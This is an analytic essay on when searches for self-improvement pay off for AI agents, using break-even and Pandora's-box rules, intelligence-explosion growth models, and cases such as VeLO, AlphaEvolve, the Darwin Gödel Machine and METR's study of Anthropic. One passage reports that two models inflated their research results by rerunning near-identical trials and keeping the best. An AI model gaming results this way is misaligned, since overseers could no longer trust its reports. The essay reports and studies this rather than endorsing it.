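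An agent could easily have concluded that there was no faster Fourier transform to find. The consultant John D. Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that N log N had seemed to be as good as anyone could do. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern had proved that N log N operations are necessary if the method never multiplies by a number larger than one in absolute value. His proof did not rule out a faster method that multiplies by larger numbers.

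On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about N (log N)^(1−ε) operations, with ε equal to 10⁻¹³. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, though he didn't expect anybody to use the algorithm soon. It saves less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation on a million samples, ignoring constant factors. It mattered because it disproved the common belief that the barrier couldn't be broken. Cook guessed that the improvement might grow.

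After seven weeks, on 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that about N times the square root of log N operations are necessary and that only very slightly more are enough. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result concerns linear circuits. A linear circuit starts from the samples, and each gate multiplies two available values by constants and adds the results. Each gate counts as one operation. The constants can be as large as necessary, so Morgenstern's restriction no longer applies. A blogger rebuilt and rechecked a computer-checkable version of the proof within a day.

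Sixty years without an improvement had been weak evidence that none existed, because it depended on who had looked and with what tools. The proof is much stronger evidence, but only about the number of gates. Real programs spend most of their running time on other things, such as moving data in and out of memory, which the model leaves out. A program could reach the limit for gates and still improve a lot by storing its data better.

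Proofs of this kind are also hard to find, because a lower limit has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a single example is enough to show that a faster method exists. Aaronson had never expected a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. An agent that had to use computing time to find such a proof would not become faster as a result. It would gain only if the proof made it give up a search it would otherwise have continued.

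Often a program needs only a cruder limit on what it can save, which is the time it already spends on the task. By Maier's estimate, again ignoring constants, a perfect method could transform a million samples about 4.5 times as fast as the usual one, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and the square root of 20 is about 4.5. If a program spends 1% of its time on transforms of this size, the perfect method would save it a little under 0.8% of its total time. The program could have known without any theorem that it would save less than 1%.

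## When does searching for self-improvements stop paying?

Even a saving of less than 1% can be worth having, depending on how hard the better method is to find and how much longer the program will run. On average, a search leaves an agent better off if:

p × s × n > K

This inequality is the break-even rule for self-improvement search, where p is the chance that the search finds an improvement, s is the amount of resources the improvement saves per use, n is the number of future uses, and K is the amount of resources the search uses.

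Suppose a search uses 5,000 units of computing time and has an even chance of finding a change that saves 1,000 units a year. The expected saving is 500 units a year, so it takes ten years to match the time spent on the search. An agent that will run for only eight more years should skip the search. But if 10,000 copies of the agent can use the result, their expected saving is 5 million units a year together, which equals the time spent on the search after about nine hours.

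The number of uses matters for people too. Conlisk reports that buyers of large appliances tend to choose cheap models that use a lot of energy, even when a more expensive one would save them money in the long run. He suggests that becoming an expert may take these buyers a lot of time and effort compared with what they could gain. Someone who buys a fridge every fifteen years has little chance to reuse what she learns, while David could use what he learned about egg cartons on every shopping trip.

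The saving per use must also account for the computation the improvement itself requires. PRODIGY, a problem-solving program from the 1980s, learned rules for steering its own search, and it had to check whether each rule applied before using it. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that such a rule helps only if its cumulative benefits outweigh the cumulative effort of testing whether it applies. Suppose a rule saves 50 steps when it applies, which happens once in 100 problems, and testing it takes one step per problem. The rule saves half a step per problem on average but takes one step to test, so the expected loss grows with every problem.

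### When to accept an improvement

The break-even rule covers a single search for a single prize. Usually an agent can try again, and each try may turn up an improvement of a different size, so it also has to decide when an improvement is good enough to stop searching. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* for a searcher he called Pandora. She faces closed boxes, each with an unknown reward. She pays a fee to open a box, can open as many as she likes, and at the end keeps the best reward she has found.

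Weitzman gives each box a reservation value, the same quantity that served as a benchmark for the students who searched for the largest sum. It is the reward z that would leave Pandora indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. Suppose every try costs c and turns up an improvement worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. The chance that a try beats z is (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it beats z by (100 − z)/2 on average. The reservation value is therefore the z for which:

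c = (100 − z)² / 200

If a try costs 8, z is 60, so the agent should keep trying until it finds an improvement worth more than 60. If a try costs 2, z rises to 80. If a try costs 50, z is zero, because a single try is worth 50 on average and the agent would only break even by starting.

When the agent can make as many of these tries as it likes, the reservation value is also the expected net value of the whole search. Each try has a 40% chance of beating 60, so the agent makes 2.5 tries on average and, at 8 per try, spends an average of 20. The improvement it accepts is worth between 60 and 100, or 80 on average. Subtracting the 20 leaves 60.

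To find z, Pandora only has to compare stopping now with opening one more box and then stopping. Weitzman proves that this calculation gives the best possible policy. The single-step assumption failed in the two-number example because one step revealed only part of an action's value, whereas opening a box reveals its full value.

The rule also covers boxes that differ. Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop when her best reward so far is higher than the reservation value of every closed box. This order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop one or both of two technologies for making a product more cheaply, but it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing.

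If the company could develop only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 on average after costs, compared with 28 for omega. If it can try both, it should start with omega, because omega's reservation value is 140 and alpha's is 70, ignoring interest and delays. If omega succeeds, the company can skip alpha and save 15, whereas if it starts with alpha, it will want to try omega next whatever happens. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average and starting with alpha is worth 75. Omega still comes first in Weitzman's version, which includes interest and delays, though its lead is smaller. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar pair of boxes the same way, saying that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the riskier one first.

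An agent looking for a better way to do one task should therefore often begin with long shots. Because it tries its best prospects first, it should expect the remaining ones to be worse and be willing to settle for less as it goes. Falling returns are normal in a well-ordered search and aren't evidence that the agent is searching badly.

### Improvements that add up, and chances the agent has to learn

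Pandora keeps only one reward, but an agent can often combine improvements. It can then judge each one by the break-even rule, but the saving from each depends on which others it has already made. If two changes each cut a program's running time by 40%, together they cut it by 64%, so the second saves only 24% of the original time. *COMPOSER*, a paper on a program that improves planners, defines the value of a change only relative to the planner that adopts it.

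Pandora also collects her reward only at the end, while an agent can start using an improvement as soon as it finds one. Weitzman notes that collecting rewards during the search can reverse the best order. A safe project that needs few resources and has modest benefits may then be the best one to try first, because it provides those benefits during the rest of the search.

The most important assumption for self-improvement is that Pandora knows the odds in advance. An agent rarely knows how many good improvements are left in its own code, and has to judge partly from how its search is going. Suppose it thinks a certain improvement has an even chance of existing. If the improvement exists, it is worth 100, and each try has a one-in-five chance of finding it. If a try uses resources worth 8, the agent should make the first one, because the expected gain is 10. If that try fails, the chance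 that the improvement exists drops to 44% and the expected gain from another try drops to 8.9, which is still more than 8. After two failures the expected gain is 7.8, so the agent should stop.

If the improvement exists, the agent will give up without finding it 64% of the time, even though each further try would have been worth 20. Giving up isn't a mistake, because the agent can't tell this case from one in which there is nothing to find.

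Learning makes the best policy harder to calculate, and Weitzman expected that the policy could become very complicated. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values still give the best policy for many ways of learning. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to automated tuning, in which one program searches for the best settings for another. Each trial takes computing time, and trying one setting also gives information about similar ones. After each trial, the tuner recalculates the expected improvement from every untried setting. It stops when no improvement is worth more than the computing time needed to try that setting.

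Xie and colleagues prove that, with a suitable method for choosing trials, this rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first trial. Many other combinations of methods did worse than that in their experiments. Most stopping rules aim to get close to the best setting and ignore the resources the trials use, so they can easily use more on tuning than the improvement is worth.

### Searching for a better way to search

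When each try uses 8 units, the agent's search is worth 60 out of a possible 100. It loses 20 units on the tries and another 20 because the improvement it accepts is worth 80 on average instead of 100. A better way of searching could recover part of these 40 units, so the next level up is a search for ways to make each try use fewer units.

Suppose the agent can find changes that each cut the cost of a try to a quarter. The formula for z can be rewritten as z = 100 − √(200c), so each cut halves the distance between z and 100. The table shows how much successive cuts are worth to an agent that will run one search and to an agent that will run ten.

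| Cost per try | Net value of a search | Gain from the latest cut, one search | Gain, ten searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | | |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.125 | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.031 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.0078 | 98.75 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 0.0020 | 99.375 | 0.625 | 6.25 |
| 0.0005 | 99.6875 | 0.3125 | 3.125 |

If finding each cut lowers an agent's net value by 6, an agent that will search once should make two cuts. They raise the value of its search from 60 to 90, which leaves 78 after subtracting 12 for finding them. An agent that will search ten times should make six cuts, because the sixth adds 6.25 and the seventh would add only 3.125.

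The agent could go up another level and look for a way to find cuts with less effort. If it reduced the effort per cut from 6 to 1.5, an agent with one search ahead would make four cuts. These would raise the value of the search to 97.5 and take 6 in effort, leaving 91.5 instead of 78. The agent should therefore be willing to spend up to 13.5 on this third level. If the third level takes 6, the agent ends up with 85.5.

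None of these levels raises the value of the best improvement above 100. A higher level can only recover what the levels below it still waste, and that amount shrinks each time a higher level yields a net gain. The recoverable amount is 40 units before the agent makes any cuts, 22 after two cuts with an overhead of 6, and 14.5 after the third level.

This shows that the tower of levels ends. Suppose using a level takes at least 6 units, however simple the level is. Seven levels above the original search would then take at least 42 units, which is more than the 40 the agent could recover. An agent with one search ahead should therefore use at most six levels. With ten searches ahead, it could recover 400 units, so the limit is 66 levels. In general, the number of worthwhile levels can't exceed the amount the agent could recover divided by the minimum a level takes. These limits are loose,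 and the agent may do best with far fewer levels.

The argument limits the number of levels only if each level uses some fixed minimum of resources. In one version of Mongin's firm, each level cost half as much as the one below, so the total stayed under 6 however many levels the firm counted. It hardly matters where that firm stops, because the levels after the tenth cost less than 0.01 combined. On a real machine, just raising the question takes a certain number of steps, so there is always a minimum, although it may be very small.

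The agent doesn't need to know which level is the last worthwhile one to limit its losses. If it limits everything above the original search to a total of 5 units, it can't end up more than 5 units worse off than if it had never thought about its method. But it may miss some gains. In the example, this limit would rule out even the first cut, which would have used 6 units and gained 20.

### What keeps the search going

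The argument relies on a fixed amount at stake, and four things can raise the stakes or lower the price of recovering them.

The number of future searches an agent expects to run can grow. In the table, each doubling of that number makes one more cut worthwhile, so an agent whose expected use keeps doubling will keep having reason to improve its search a little further. Copying a program has the same effect but can happen much faster, since a company can put it on thousands more machines in a day.

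The search itself can also come to require fewer resources. Suppose a search that takes 5,000 units today will take only 2,500 in a year because of better tools. An agent with twelve years left to run would save an expected 6,000 units by searching now, for a net gain of 1,000. If it waits a year, it would save an expected 5,500 units, for a net gain of 3,000. A search can therefore be worthwhile but premature, and an agent that has rightly stopped searching may have good reason to start again later.

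The last possibility is that improvements compound. A program can't save more time than it uses, but an agent's output may have no such limit. Suppose an agent with 90 days left produces 100 units a day and can find a change that raises its output by 10%, but the search uses up 1,000 units. The change would gain it only 900 units, so it should not search. If it already produced 200 units a day, the same change would gain 1,800 units and be worth finding. Each improvement of this kind makes the next one more valuable, and may also make it quicker to find if the agent uses its new abilities in the search.

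But the easy improvements are found first, and later ones take more work. Growth economists have a model of the balance between these effects, and several groups have recently applied it to AI systems that do AI research.

### A model of compounding improvements

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the model as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

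A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers, who may duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

If people do the research, E depends on how many of them there are. If the software does its own research, E grows with A. Chan and colleagues take the two to be proportional, because software that runs twice as efficiently can run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines. Putting a multiple of A in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, where c is a constant:

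(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β. As the software improves, growth accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with automated researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the machines can run only one researcher, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. Each doubling lets the same machines run twice as many researchers. If each doubling also needs three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows down. The first doubling needs 2 papers from one researcher and takes two months, the second needs 6 papers from two researchers and takes three months, and the third needs 18 papers from four researchers and takes four and a half months.

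If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, so progress speeds up. Progress speeds up when this factor is below two and slows down when it is above two, because the number of researchers also doubles each time. If extra researchers don't get in each other's way, r is the number of times the software doubles each time total research doubles. It is about 0.63 in the slowing example and 1.71 in the accelerating one.

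The model treats quality as one number, so it doesn't distinguish between running more copies of the same researcher and building a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard models for this. Chan and colleagues share the concern, noting that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, making existing researchers more efficient to run could hit a limit that making them more capable would overcome.

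### Slower is not the same as unprofitable

The value of r determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down, so r falling below 1 is not in itself a reason for a self-improving agent to stop searching for improvements. Whether the next improvement is worth the effort depends on how long the agent will be able to use it.

Suppose the automated researchers in the slowing example could do paid work instead, and each would earn 1 a month. The third doubling takes four researchers four and a half months, so they give up 18 in earnings. The machines can then run eight researchers, who earn 4 a month more than before and make up the 18 in another four and a half months. Every doubling likewise pays for itself in as much time as it took. Another doubling is therefore worthwhile if it would take less than half the remaining time.

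If the machines have five years left to run, the agent should make six doublings, which take 41.6 months, or more than two thirds of the period. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so returns slow from the start, but self-improvement remains worthwhile until the sixth is finished. The machines can then run 64 researchers, who earn 1,180 in the remaining 18.4 months. The total would have been 1,076 with five doublings and only 60 with none. A seventh doubling would take 22.8 months, which is more time than is left.

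Conversely, in the accelerating example, an agent with three months left should not improve itself at all. The first doubling would take two months, and two researchers could then earn 2 in the last month. One researcher working all three months would earn 3.

An agent can also improve a great deal while its growth slows. If λ is 1 and β is 2, r is 0.5 and the software improves by the same amount every year. Its growth rate falls towards zero, but in the model its quality has no upper limit. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes roughly 30 times better in just under a year. Forethought's related analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, accordingly treats the initial speed of progress and the returns to research as separate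 parameters.

### What brings acceleration to an end

Taken literally, the accelerating example reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, because 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + ... = 8. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, since software will reach computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far away they are.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, even without those limits, improvement happens in rounds, and an improved system can't start on the next round until it exists. Training a new AI system can take months. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit before any given date, so quality stays finite. It can still grow faster than exponentially, because each round may achieve more than the last. An agent also shouldn't start a round it doesn't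 have time to finish, such as a three-month round with two months left, whatever the value of r (Ord's name for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β).

Acceleration can also end because the agent can improve only some of its parts. Suppose a program spends half its time on each of two tasks and can find ways to speed up only one of them. Making that task ten times as fast makes the whole program about 1.8 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast raises this to 1.98, and no further speedup of that task can make the program twice as fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" for this reason. A spurt fades when the part that AI improves easily is no longer the bottleneck. It can also fade because a part is close to its limit. A routine that already uses 50%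 of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Each of these parts has a fixed amount to recover, so the argument about the tower applies to it, even if the agent can still improve a lot elsewhere.

Factors outside the software may also help progress accelerate. In the fullest model that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better AI brings in more income, which pays for more computers and data, which lead to better AI. Each loop adds to a total, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. If the software loop contributes 0.7 and the loops through income contribute 0.4, the total is 1.1, so progress accelerates even though better software alone would not have been enough. An agent that looked only at its own code would wrongly expect its progress to slow down.

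### Estimating whether to search

To apply the break-even rule, the agent has to estimate the chance of success, the saving, the number of uses and the effort the search takes. Making these estimates also takes effort and, like any other computation, is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does.

Suppose the search that takes 5,000 units is certain to find a change, but the agent doesn't know whether the change will save 1,000 units a year or nothing. Both are equally likely, so the expected saving is still 500 units a year. An agent with eight years left would expect to save 4,000 units, so it shouldn't search. If a quick study could reveal which case it is in, it would search only when the saving is real, and would gain a net 3,000 units half the time. The study is therefore worth up to 1,500 units.

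A study of this kind is another level in the tower, and the same limit applies. If the study uses 200 units, an agent could look for a way to do it with fewer, but finding one can't save more than 200.

Small improvements take many tests to confirm. *COMPOSER* describes a program that tests each change and adopts it only if it is likely to improve performance. When results vary a lot from one problem to the next, the number of tests needed to detect an improvement is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If 100 tests are enough to detect a saving of 10%, a saving of 5% takes about 400 and a saving of 1% takes about 10,000. As an agent uses up its large improvements, it therefore needs more tests to confirm each new one and gains less from it. Further search can stop being worthwhile even if the agent still has plenty of promising ideas.

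Estimating r is harder still. When growth is steady, researchers can divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. If quality doubles four times while effort doubles three times, r is about 1.3. But Chan and colleagues warn that computing power also grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover. Some of the progress credited to research may have come from that growth, in which case r is lower than estimated. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make to a system after its initial training, so r could be higher. Published central estimates fall on both sides of 1.

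Cunningham and colleagues suggest getting better evidence from an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but they admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

An agent can sometimes decide whether to continue without knowing r. If it could spend its research time on paid work instead, as in the example above, another doubling is worthwhile only if it takes less than half of the remaining time. Suppose the last doubling took ten months and the agent has no reason to expect the next one to be quicker. If it has fifteen months left, it should stop searching for improvements, because ten months is more than half of that time.

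## What have self-improving systems spent and gained?

Developers usually report how much a system improved, but less often what resources they used to improve it, so the break-even rule is hard to apply to most real projects. It can be applied to VeLO, a Google project, because both figures are public, though the answer changed when someone else measured the gain.

### An optimizer that took 4,000 TPU-months

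A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on training examples. An optimizer is the rule that sets each adjustment. People designed the common ones, such as Adam, by hand. In *VeLO*, Metz and Harrison (2022) instead trained a neural network to do the optimizer's job.

The researchers trained the optimizer with an evolutionary strategy. It shifts the optimizer's parameters slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, trains a model with each version, and then moves the parameters towards the version whose model ends with the smaller error. Repeating this on many kinds of model took about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on a single TPU, one of Google's machine-learning chips.

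*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) summarises the original claims that VeLO was 4 times as fast as Adam with a well-chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment) on half of the test tasks, and 16 times as fast on 14% of the tasks. If all the tasks take equally long with Adam, and VeLO only matches Adam's speed on the other half, VeLO would save about 40% of the training time. Users would then have to replace about 10,000 TPU-months of Adam training to recover the 4,000 used to train VeLO, which is plausible for a company that trains thousands of models.

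But *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* tested VeLO on a separate set of benchmark tasks and found that it reduced training error no faster than its competitors. It also needed tuning after all, because users must specify the number of training steps in advance. If VeLO saves no compute per use, no number of uses can recover the compute that went into the search. The two evaluations used different tasks and rivals, so a particular user's results may fall somewhere between them.

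VeLO applied learning only one level up, to the optimizer itself. The evolutionary strategy that produced it was a standard method, and was no better at finding optimizers after 4,000 TPU-months than at the start.

### How much of the gain was tuning?

The choice of baseline also explains much of a wider disagreement about optimizers. Most developers of language models have long used AdamW, a variant of Adam, although many papers have claimed that some alternative is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and Hall (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that researchers had tuned the new optimizers more carefully than AdamW.

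On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW about twice as fast. Poor tuning of AdamW could therefore account for even the largest gains claimed for new optimizers, and trying a few learning rates takes far less effort than inventing an optimizer.

Wen and Hall tuned ten optimizers thoroughly and compared them at the end of training, on models of four sizes. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, still beat AdamW, but their speedup over it shrank from 1.4 times on models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion.

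A speedup that shrinks as models grow can still save more computation in total. By a common rule of thumb, developers should increase a model's training text in proportion to its parameters, so a model 12 times as large takes about 144 times as much computation to train. A speedup of 1.4 times saves 29% of the computation for the smaller model, while a speedup of 1.1 times saves 9% for the larger one, which is about 46 times as much in absolute terms. If the speedup keeps shrinking, however, it could disappear at the size of the largest models in 2026, which are far bigger than any in the comparison.

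Checking this directly would take a lot of compute, because a fair comparison requires many training runs with different settings. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore tuned mainly on models with 124 and 210 million parameters and extrapolated to models with up to 720 million. It also timed the steps, since an optimizer that needs fewer steps may take longer on each one. A developer who wants to know what a new optimizer would save on a huge model has to run similar experiments first or trust the extrapolation.

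### Speeding up the machines underneath

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, AlphaEvolve tests each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes.

Google DeepMind reported that one of the resulting programs, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company did not publish how much computing the search used. At that rate, even if the search had occupied every computer Google owns for a whole day, the rule would have recovered that computing time in less than five months.

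AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in Gemini's training by 23%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one of a model's basic mathematical operations on a chip. The speedup reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time and that speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and shortened Gemini's training time by about 1%, so the system sped up the production of its own successor. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that the feedback took months.

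OpenAI has since reported a larger saving. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels used to run the company's models for customers, which, together with other kernel improvements, cut serving costs by 20%. If the same saving applied to automated researchers, the company could run 25% more of them on the same budget, though each would be no better at research. The company also had to invest in tools to check that the new kernels gave correct results, which adds to the cost.

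### Agents that rewrite their own code

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) comes closer to a system that improves its own improver. It takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model instructions and tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies a record of its failures and rewrites part of its own program to make a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, the system tests it and adds it to the archive. The language model stays the same throughout.

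After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, up from 20% at the start. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. If the better agent costs no more to use than the original and each extra fault it repairs is worth $5, the improvement is worth an average of $1.50 per attempt. The agent would then have to attempt about 14,700 repairs to cover the cost of the run, which is a lot for a small team but very little for a company that sells coding agents. The gain lasts only until a better language model makes the changes unnecessary.

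Two further runs tested which parts of the method mattered. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and the system could not keep improving. This suggests that the agents in the full system had become better at modifying agents as well as at repairing software, which makes sense because both are programming tasks. In the other run, the system had no archive and always modified its most recent agent, and it made very little progress. Such runs cost $22,000 each, so repeating them often enough to rule out luck would be expensive.

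The system could not change its rule for picking agents from the archive, and people later found a better rule. An agent with a good score may be a poor starting point. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the problems and its descendants solve 38%, 40% and 42%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants solve 45%, 48% and 51%. A search that ranks agents by their own scores will favor A, even though B's descendants score higher.

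The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the results of all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this as an approximation to the original Gödel machine, which also had to value a rewrite by what it would lead to. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's inventors reported better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved, in fewer hours of processor time. The search became more efficient, but human researchers made that improvement, and their time isn't counted in the resources reported for either machine.

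Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey, changes its own tools while working on a task. This avoids a large search beforehand, but a tool made for a single repair is worthwhile only if its benefit to that repair outweighs the work of making it.

### Can a model invent a better training method?

All these systems could quickly test whether a change had worked. AI research also includes deciding what to try and interpreting unclear results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment on this by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training, and gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time.

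Human researchers had recently published such a technique, called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it, so its gain over the older methods served as the standard. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at equal running times the legitimate part of the improvement was 15%. Claude Fable 5's figure was 2% in Owen's full report, which is reported as no improvement in the summary.

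Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it apparently recognised the problem.

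Someone also has to check an agent's work, and a bill for processor time leaves that out. An agent that accepted its own inflated results would adopt useless changes and count them as progress. SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, which did better but still did not match the published result. Owen and Bye conclude that the models still have difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

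*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors rejected both results.

These experiments gave agents a whole project to do alone. Inside AI companies, people still choose many of the projects and notice when something has gone wrong, so the models can be useful long before they could replace a research team.

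### A company that improves its models faster

From August to October 2026, staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

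The public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help competitors.

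METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, based on ratings by the company's models, that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

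In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training later.

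Epoch AI's data make this plausible, since three of its four measures of AI capability sped up, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than its continuation. METR itself thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, and it based its view of the later months partly on evidence that isn't public.

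We also don't know what resources the acceleration required. Anthropic dropped a planned check by METR of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much extra labour the models must have supplied. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training, so doubling the overall pace with better software alone requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

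The faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. That labour is cheap compared with hiring ten times as many people, if they could be found, but it runs on chips that the company could have used for something else.

### Is computing power for experiments the bottleneck?

A doubled pace isn't enough to work out r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Most estimates of r come from older data. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Forethought's 2025 analysis of how fast AI software might improve used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress would slow down if r were 0.4 and accelerate sharply if it were 3.6.

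The recent acceleration could narrow the range only if we knew how much research effort had grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Suppose a company's software doubles in quality three times in a year, while its research labour, human and artificial, doubles four times. If its computing power for experiments doubles once, total effort has doubled 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.65 times, and r is 3 / 2.65, or about 1.13. If that computing power doubles three times instead, total effort has doubled 3.55 times, and r is about 0.85. An outsider who sees only the improvement in the software and the growth in labour can't tell whether r is above or below 1.

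In this model, an r slightly above 1 also isn't enough for acceleration if the number of chips stays fixed. If labour doubles whenever software quality doubles, total effort grows by only 0.55 doublings each time, so r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The threshold is lower if better software also makes each automated researcher more able. For example, if each doubling of software quality triples the useful labour, r has to exceed only about 1.15.

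Some economists expect a tighter limit, where extra labour adds almost nothing once experiments are using all the available computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's acceleration rules out this strong version, because the company roughly doubled its pace by adding labour while its computing power grew no faster than before. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

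Tadepalli disputes the premise about computing power. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company also had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but a company can shift chips to experiments without using more chips to train its released models. If Anthropic did so, its experience is much weaker evidence against the cooks-and-ovens view than Davidson supposes.

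Extra chips should be counted among the resources used in the search, and an agent that couldn't obtain more chips should not expect the same return. The AI's contribution would still have value, since better researchers may be the reason the chips were worth adding.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support to each side. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders have typically overestimated the computation used to train Anthropic's models, so they have probably credited too little of the progress to software, which would make their estimates of r too low. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If outsiders have underestimated how much of it goes into experiments, their estimates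 of r could be too high.

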